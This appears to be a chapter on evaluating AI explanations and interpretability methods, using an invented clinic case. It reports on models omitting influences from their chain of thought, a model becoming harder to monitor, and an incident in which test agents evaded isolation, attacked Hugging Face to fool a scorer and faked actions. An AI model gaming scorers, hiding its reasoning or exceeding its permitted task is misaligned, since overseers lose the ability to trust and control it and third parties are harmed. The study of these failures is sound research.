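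Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations at one layer. The variation they miss can matter a good deal to the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

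Barez and colleagues discuss faults that include features that never become active, duplicate features, and broad features that split into narrower ones. They also point out that a second autoencoder, trained from different random starting weights, may find different features. A feature labelled "asthma" would give the clinic a useful lead, but its absence from the list would not show that the model ignores asthma.

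### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show how the model got from the notes to the recommendation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to connect the features into a chain of steps.

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a block of units that transforms the information at each token. The researchers train a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the blocks' outputs from their inputs. They then replace the blocks with the transcoder's features. For the prompt they want to explain, they hold the attention pattern fixed and add corrections for what the features miss, so that the altered model gives exactly the original output.

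One feature's direct effect on a later one is its strength multiplied by a constant, provided attention is held fixed. A program calculates these effects, draws a graph from the words of the prompt to the output, and removes the weak links. A person then groups related features and names the groups. The researchers then suppress or swap a group in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

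In one example from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step it never wrote down.

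The same paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Without the corrections, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original, Claude 3.5 Haiku, about half the time. The graphs also don't show why the attention step moved information where it did. These figures are from 2025 and describe a fairly small model, but newer models are not obviously better understood. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

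### Words a model is ready to write

A newer method looks only for concepts that the model could readily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They take the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and calculate how a small change there would alter the final layer at that token and every later token $t'$. They average the result over token positions and a thousand texts:

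$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's last step produces a ranked list of words. Across many contexts, such activations make the model more likely to write these words, either immediately or later. $J_\ell$ is averaged over many contexts because a calculation from one text would mix this general tendency with how the model was using a concept in that text.

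When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the request or the answer. In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared, a sign that the model had recognised it was being tested. Removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such findings could help detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in other areas, before it appears in the output.

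Further training gave some evidence that these representations affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the representations the training had added.

However, the lens detects only a minority of the model's features. When researchers suppressed those features, the model could still write fluently and make many inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the remaining activity with the brain circuits that control a reader's breathing and posture. If the comparison is apt, even a perfectly honest report by the model would leave out most of what produced its answer. The lens, which the Anthropic team considers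 only an approximation, is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token and gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's own explanation directly with a trace of its computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Text about arithmetic usually describes addition that way, and the model had learned to write such text.

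A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be faithful. The model reads this text as it writes, so the steps can affect the answer, and in a long calculation the model may rely on them. But the text need not include everything that affected the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought omits things that influenced its answer. The researchers gave a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's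 R1 in 39%.

They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of why the model had chosen it.

The rate depends a good deal on the hint and the scoring. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 acknowledged the influence of their cues 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without this kind of reasoning. None of these figures is a general rate of unfaithfulness, but they do show that when a model doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had no effect. In the invented case, the referring doctor's sentence works just like the remark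 about the professor, and it may have influenced the recommendation even if the recommendation discusses only fever and oxygen.

### Explanations that help people predict

These tests work only on models that are misled by the hint, and newer models are misled less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests will become less informative as models improve. It proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

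They turned records from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, into yes-or-no questions. A model answered each question and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a second record that differed from the first in at most two facts, and asked another model, the predictor, how the first model would answer it. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

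$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. Suppose a doctor at the invented clinic can predict the language model's recommendation for 70 of 100 similar patients without reading its reasons, and for 79 after reading them. The gain is 9 out of a possible 30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised average accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%. The results held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, and explanations did not help for some combinations of model and dataset.

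An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers even if it draws on no knowledge of the model's own workings, because a sensible account of a heart patient helps the reader guess what any competent model would say. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The study is therefore some evidence of self-knowledge, but another model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

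All five predictors also guessed wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, and in around 7% for the larger and newer models. Averages don't show these shared failures. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of taking no active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

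Some of the remaining error comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs, but this is a minor part of it, at least for the two models the researchers checked. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, while a perfect predictor of its usual answers would have reached 77.8%.

The hint tests and this study are compatible. The clinic's model might cite fever and low oxygen, which would help a doctor predict its recommendations for other patients, but still leave out the referring doctor's sentence. The study was also narrower than its title suggests. The questions came from tables, the predictors were language models, not people, and the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues say that an average of this kind may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

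### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Developers also read chains of thought, usually with other software, to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. This works only as long as the text reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

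The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and it sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The statement therefore does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in everyday use. It does mean that a clean chain of thought from Astra is less reassuring than one from Sol, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the text.

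The design of future models may matter more. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

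### The inquiry into the July 2026 incident

Outside researchers relied mainly on chains of thought when they tried to explain a serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a language model that can act on a computer over long periods. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

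Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. Investigators of software failures rarely have this much text about what the software was trying to do.

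METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be after information about how the automated scorer worked, although the obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Many of the tasks were impossible using the permitted method, and the agents had already found another way to produce the expected answers. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

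The assumption was false. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. A reader with only a log of their actions could hardly have learned that so much of what they did was based on a mistaken belief about the scorer. Many of the agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and went ahead anyway.

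To get counts, the investigators used software to tag every motive that appeared in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
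| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. When the software was limited to one primary motive per agent, it labelled about 60% of the agents with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or earlier attempts. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that its staff had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.

The investigators had other reasons for caution. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of Sol. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents in the attack had faked some of their actions, although every example the investigators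 found was a small and obvious trial.

The agents' interest in the scorer is nonetheless the best-supported part of the explanation. It appears in nearly all the sampled transcripts, and many of the same agents had been working on ways to fool the scorer for days before the attack. The 60% figure has much weaker support. OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not change its situation and test whether its behaviour changed. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how training had produced such behaviour, which a developer would need to know before it could be confident of a fix.

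### What an ordinary user can take from the text

The doctor at the invented clinic has none of these records. Probes, autoencoders and circuit tracing all need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to customers. Somebody with the right skills can apply the Jacobian lens to an open model, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does in a small example, but the results are of little use for explaining a different, commercial model. Customers often can't read the chain of thought either, because many products show only a summary or nothing. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning in its public report.

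The most dependable way for the doctor to use the reasons given with the recommendation is to check them. If one reason is that the patient's oxygen is low, the doctor can look at the chart, and if another cites a guideline, the doctor can read it. A sound argument from true facts supports the recommendation even if the model reached it in another way. But the argument may leave out a fact that should have changed the conclusion, as MYCIN's advice on cholera did.

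Asking a language model why it gave an answer is less informative than it seems. MYCIN answered that question from a record of the rules it had used, whereas a language model writes new text that fits the conversation so far. Since another model's explanation is nearly as useful for predicting the model's behavior, the doctor might treat the reply as a comment from a well-read colleague who has seen the same notes. It may raise something worth checking, but it is not a record of what happened inside the model.

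The doctor can learn more by changing the notes and asking again, as the engineer did with the scanner mark. Each run should be a new conversation, so that the model does not see its earlier answer, and the doctor needs several runs because the answers vary. Suppose the model recommends admission in 18 of 20 runs with the referring doctor's sentence and in 8 of 20 without it. The sentence then clearly affects the recommendation for this patient, even if the model's written reasons don't mention it. The doctor could answer the clinic's other question by making the same comparison with and without "asthma".

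A doctor with a waiting patient does not have time for this, so the clinic would do better to try it on old cases before adopting the model. The clinic can also ask the vendor which behaviours it has looked for inside the model, how, and in which version.

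## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

A vendor that has studied its own model may explain it to the clinic with a heat map, a list of internal features or a diagram of a circuit. The clinic then has to find out whether the explanation is true of the tool, and doctors cannot do this by judging whether it makes medical sense. If the tool relies on the scanner mark, a heat map that highlights the shadow on the lung will look right to a radiologist even though it is false.

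People who use explanations at work still often check them this way. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked.

### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out the usual scheme for evaluating explanations in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). At the most demanding level, real users do their real work. The clinic's doctors would diagnose patients with and without explanations, and researchers would compare the results. One level down, people who need not be doctors do a simplified task, such as predicting the tool's answer from an explanation. At the least demanding level, a program calculates a score without human participants,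 for example how far the output falls when the program removes the pixels that a heat map highlights.

The demanding levels come closer to what matters in the clinic, but they don't test whether an explanation is true of the system. Doctors might do better with a false heat map because it makes them look at the image for longer, and a true explanation might be too complicated to help anyone. Whether explanations improve people's decisions is therefore a separate question, tested in separate experiments.

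Researchers mostly work at the cheapest level. Moshkovitz and her co-authors had a language model read 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. (In a spot check, the model agreed with a human reader on 22 of 25 answers.)

### Four properties to measure

Barez and colleagues measure how faithfully a method explains a network's parts by comparing the importance it gives each part with the change in behaviour when researchers alter that part. The same comparison works for parts of an input. If a method gives the mark 0.6 and the shadow 0.2, and removing them lowers the output by 0.65 and 0.25 respectively, its scores are close to the measured effects.

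Completeness here means how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, whereas in the impossibility theorem for feature attribution it meant only that the shares add up. Suppose a language model's loss is normally 2.0. It rises to 6.0 when researchers wipe out one layer's activations, but only to 2.4 when they replace those activations with a version rebuilt from labelled features. The rebuilt version avoids 3.6 of the 4.0 increase, so the features account for 90% of the layer's effect on the loss. An explanation can be faithful but very incomplete. "The mark raises the output" would be true of the tool even if few of the clinic's images carried the mark, but it would then explain little of the tool's behaviour.

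A stable method gives the same explanation when something irrelevant changes, such as a random seed, a setting of the method or the wording of a patient's notes. Stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is true, because a heat map that always highlights the middle of the image is also stable.

For an explanation to be causally valid, the parts of the network it identifies should be necessary, so that the behaviour disappears without them, and sufficient, so that it survives when researchers neutralise everything else. They should also be specific, so that altering them leaves other behaviours unchanged. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report every property, not just the favourable ones, though they admit that a full evaluation takes a lot of resources and that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary.

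### Removing what the explanation names

The simplest test is to remove the parts of the input that are supposed to matter. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for input $x$, and let $R$ be the parts that the explanation names. Researchers commonly calculate two quantities:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency loss} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency loss. In the invented case, the tool gave 0.95 for the patient's image, 0.30 without the mark, and 0.70 with the mark but no shadow. An explanation that names the mark therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency loss of 0.25. One that names the shadow has a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency loss of 0.65, so the mark is the better explanation on both measures.

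A bad explanation can pass by naming nearly the whole image, because removing everything always changes the output and keeping everything never does. Researchers therefore compare explanations that name equally large parts of the image. A bad explanation can also pass because an unfamiliar grey patch may lower the output wherever it is placed, a problem that LIME shares. Greying out random patches of the same size helps to show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliarity. ROAR retrains the network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but it then tests a new network rather than the one in use.

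A true explanation can also fail one measure and pass another. In the earlier image, any one of 20 patches is enough for the tool to recognise the hospital and raise its output. If an explanation names one of these patches, it fails the removal measure because removing that patch doesn't change the output, even though the tool does use it. The explanation passes the other measure because keeping only that patch preserves the output completely.

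### Measures that disagree

This kind of conflict also arises in ordinary cases. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) build a small four-feature model that gives one input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each assigning a number to every feature. The removal measures count only the two highest-ranked features.

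| Explanation | Numbers assigned | Squared error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the two features it ranks as most important are almost useless on their own, leaving a score of 1 when all the others are removed.

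Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is faulty. A list of important features could mean that the output depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that the numbers predict what each change would do. One of these can be true while another is false, so the measure should match the use. A doctor who fears that the tool relies on the mark needs to see the output without it. If the doctor instead wants to know whether the lungs alone would have led to the diagnosis, the test is to keep only the lungs and look at the output.

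Sometimes the setting narrows the choice. American lenders that refuse credit must give the principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved profile as the reference. But the interpretation gives two examples of acceptable comparisons, with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants. These can produce different reasons, so the law leaves part of the choice open.

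Larger comparisons also show that measures of faithfulness can disagree. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of systems that read documents, found that two of its measures did not correlate with the others. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) compares two image models, one of which placed its heat maps more accurately on the region people had marked as relevant. Three measures based on adding or removing parts of the image ranked the two models differently. A seller who reports only one measure may have picked the one that makes its method look best.

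### Comparing with a random network

If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network as for one with random weights, which has learned nothing, the explanation cannot be describing what the trained network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the heat maps. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation still showed the object's outlines after the researchers had randomized the upper layers, on which the network's answer depends. A simple edge detector can draw similar outlines without any network.

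*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this comparison for every kind of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. The paper collects similar results from AI, including sparse autoencoders that find apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights.

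To run the comparison, researchers score the explanation of the trained network, then apply the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and score those explanations as well. If $k$ of the random versions score at least as high as the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

If none of 20 random versions scores as high, $p$ is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If three score as high, $p$ is 4/21, or about 19%, and the explanation is not clearly better than an explanation of an untrained network. For most post hoc methods this test takes little compute, because the random versions need no training.

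The paper tries this test on probes. Using any layer of BERT, an older language model, the probes could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than random guessing. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions. Much of this information is already in the individual words and survives a pass through random layers, so comparing probes with guessing overstates what the network contributes.

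Some findings hold up under this comparison. Researchers had claimed that language models represent where places are in the world. In a small model, probes on the place names alone, before any further processing, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Probes after random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on random layers, which supports the claim that the model had learned something about geography.

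The paper itself calls this a low bar. A feature that responds to the scanner mark might be wrongly labelled "pneumonia". The label would still pass the test, because the tool learned the mark from its training data and so the feature would vanish in a random network.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers usually do not know what a network has learned, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is correct. They can test an explanation method by putting a shortcut into the training data, confirming that the network has learned it, and then checking whether the method finds it.

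Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, did this with networks that recognise sounds. They paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one network on clips with the companion and a clean one on clips without it. They then tested the first network on both kinds of clip. Each score below is the average of that network's accuracy on the target sound and its accuracy on all other sounds.

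| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without companion | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Nothing about clocks |

Four networks did significantly worse without the companion, so they had learned the shortcut. The dog network had not.

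The method masks short stretches of a clip to find those that affect the answer, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model picks out the ideas that recur across 30 clips. An idea counts only if it came from at least three of the six models. The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the birds it gave only "Continuous Sound", which might help an auditor who listens to the clips identify the wind as the shortcut.

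None of the companions appeared in the explanations of the five clean networks, so in that sense there were no false alarms. But the explanation of the clean applause network included "Beep" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think that the audio models mistook applause for an explosion, and that the beeps were background music that the method had cut off abruptly. They count finding such unplanned sounds as a strength, but it is also a drawback, because an auditor who did not know which sound the researchers had planted would have had to investigate both sounds.

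A method could pass a test like this without examining the network. Laughter was present in the applause clips, so a program that only described the training data would have reported it. The dog network tests for this, because its clips contained clocks that it had not learned to use, and the method did not report them. This is a good check, but it covers only one network. Planted shortcuts also tend to be things that have names, so a method that finds laughter might still miss a compression trace that no listener or language model could describe.

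### Intervening inside the network

If an explanation holds some internal part responsible for a behaviour, researchers can switch that part off. Let $M$ be the average strength of the behaviour. For a set of parts $S$, Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M \text{ with } S \text{ switched off}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M \text{ with only } S \text{ active}}{M}$$

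Suppose adding the scanner mark to an image raises the invented tool's output by 0.60 on average. An engineer suppresses a group of internal features labelled "scanner mark", and the rise shrinks to 0.12, which gives a necessity of 80%. Suppressing a random group of the same size reduces the rise only to 0.54, a necessity of 10%. The comparison matters because a network has so many parts that damaging almost any large group will change something.

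The engineer also checks whether suppressing the labelled group changes other behaviours. It changes the tool's response to shadows by 0.04 and to fluid around the lung by 0.08, compared with 0.48 for the mark. The specificity is the mark's share of all three changes, 0.48 out of 0.60, or 80%. A group that lowered every response equally would score 33%, and its label would be misleading.

An explanation can pass a test of sufficiency perfectly while describing only half of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing because the other still works, so each looks unnecessary. Yet "A does it" and "B does it" both pass the test of sufficiency perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help choose between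 them, because they are equally simple.

A different intervention shows that A and B both matter. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead contradicts the explanation that only A matters. In this example the researcher knows where to intervene. Large networks have many duplicated routes, some of which operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would reveal them is an unsolved problem.

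### Predicting what the system will do next

Mayne and colleagues scored language models' explanations by using them to predict the models' behavior on new inputs. This test is the closest to the clinic's problem with unforeseen failures, but an explanation can pass it easily if the new inputs resemble the old ones.

One version of the invented tool reports pneumonia whenever the mark is present. A vendor explains that the tool examines the lungs and is always right. This false explanation correctly predicts the tool's answer on 1,900 of the developer's 2,000 test images, or 95%. All 100 wrong predictions are for pneumonia images without the mark or healthy images with it. To show that the explanation is false, a test has to include enough of these images, and somebody has to think of the rival explanation, that the tool relies on the mark, before choosing them.

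*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a language model that translates into Spanish. Suppose every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word could represent "doctor", which would mean the model is guessing people's sex from their job, or "male", which would mean it is only using their sex to choose the grammatical gender. Sentences like those in the training data cannot distinguish the two, so researchers need sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs.

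Software now runs many prediction tests without human help. For example, a language model reads the label of a sparse autoencoder feature and guesses which texts activate the feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that earlier work found that different scores from such tests can disagree about the same label. They combined three scores and applied them to 16,384 features of a language model.

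They then compared the automatic verdicts with a reference set of 233 features. Some were noisy, meaning that the texts activating them had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. A rule based on the scores alone accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. Three experts, each using software that extended their judgements to the full set, identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but they also rejected more good labels than the rule did. One of the researchers built the reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and it was weighted towards hard cases. The 58% is therefore not a general error rate, but it is a good reason not to accept thousands of labels on the basis of high automatic scores alone.

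### What a warning is worth

Papers on explanation methods often report how many known shortcuts a method found. That figure means little without the number of times the method reported a shortcut that did not exist.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 X-ray tools rely on a shortcut like the scanner mark, and that a method flags 160 (80%) of them. The other 800 tools have no such shortcut.

| | False alarms in 60% of clean tools | False alarms in 5% of clean tools |
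|---|---|---|
| Tools with the shortcut, flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Clean tools, flagged | 480 | 40 |
| Chance that a flagged tool has the shortcut | 160/640 = 25% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Chance that an unflagged tool has it | 40/360 = 11% | 40/800 = 5% |

Both methods find 80% of the shortcuts. But a flag from the method with many false alarms raises the clinic's estimate only from 20% to 25%, which makes it hardly worth using. A flag from the method with fewer false alarms would justify painting out the mark on some images and rerunning the tool on them before anyone relied on it.

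The result also depends on the starting figure. If the clinic already knows that the developer's hospitals used the marked scanner mostly for very ill patients, it might start from 50% instead of 20%. A flag would then raise the chance to 57% with the poor method and 94% with the good one. This is one reason to find out how the developer collected its data before buying an explanation.

Small studies provide little evidence about how often a method raises false alarms. Bolaños and colleagues had five clean networks, and no planted sound was reported in any of them. A method with a false alarm rate of 45% would do as well about one time in 20, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need about 60 clean networks with no false alarms. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a false alarm, since "Beep" and "Explosion"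 might.

### Whether interpretation can anticipate failures

Lee and colleagues argue that rigorous interpretation should count as a way of evaluating a model, alongside test scores. It could reveal a shortcut that test scores miss before the shortcut causes a failure in use. They require claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, meaning that researchers must be able to test whether a claim is wrong, find the same mechanism again, and use it to predict which inputs will cause failures.

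They have had some successes. In one study of knee X-rays, a concept bottleneck model became significantly more accurate when experts corrected the findings it had estimated, though experts had chosen in advance which findings it would estimate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the record with sparse autoencoders is weaker. Altering a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature associated with refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

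Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues think the field lacks the foundations for such claims because it developed methods before deciding what they were for. Of the 617 papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Of the 34 people who answered their questionnaire, 18 had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Even so, 26 had found explanations at least moderately helpful. That may be because explanations help people find bugs, though people who like these tools were probably more willing to answer.

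The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lee and colleagues describe what interpretation could do if it met scientific standards, and Moshkovitz and colleagues present evidence that most current work does not meet them. A clinic buying a tool this year should give more weight to the critique. It can still use an explanation as a lead, as the engineer did with the scanner mark. But it should not treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety unless the vendor can say how often its method misses known faults. A vendor that claims to have anticipated a failure should be able to describe, before running the tool, a set of images the tool will get wrong. If the tool reads those images correctly, the explanation was false.

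## Testing whether explanations help people rely on the system rightly

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader make better decisions. To test this, researchers have to give people advice, some of it wrong, and record whether they follow it.

### How researchers run the experiment

Researchers usually compare three conditions: people decide alone, see the system's answer, or see the answer with an explanation. Comparing the first condition with the third measures the combined benefit of the answer and its explanation. To isolate what the explanation adds, researchers compare the second with the third.

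They can assign each person at random to one condition or have everyone go through all three. The second design needs fewer people, but people improve with practice, which may make the last condition look more effective than it is.

A test of whether explanations help people rely on a system rightly has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment that used only cases in which the advice was correct, which the paper lists among its limitations. In such a study, people do better the more they follow the advice, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to follow it would look like a success.

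Researchers should then report two rates:

$$r = \frac{\text{right advice accepted}}{\text{all right advice}}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{wrong advice rejected}}{\text{all wrong advice}}$$

Underreliance is $1 - r$ and overreliance is $1 - w$. If the system is right in a share $s$ of cases, the user's final accuracy is

$$s\,r + (1 - s)\,w$$

This formula assumes that rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, as in a yes-or-no task. A doctor who rejects a wrong "no pneumonia" reports pneumonia and is right. With more than two possible answers, a doctor can reject a wrong one and replace it with another wrong one.

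Suppose the doctors at the invented clinic accept 92% of the tool's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. When the tool also shows explanations, they accept 97% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

| Doctors' final accuracy | Tool right in 95% of cases | Tool right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90.4% | 79.2% |
| With explanations | 93.7% | 70.2% |

In both columns, the doctors agree with the tool more often when they see explanations, so they catch 30% of its errors instead of 60%. Accuracy goes up in the first column only because the tool is rarely wrong there. To break even, the tool must be right about 86% of the time, because the doctors gain 5 percentage points on its right answers and lose 30 on its wrong ones, so it takes six right answers to offset each wrong one.

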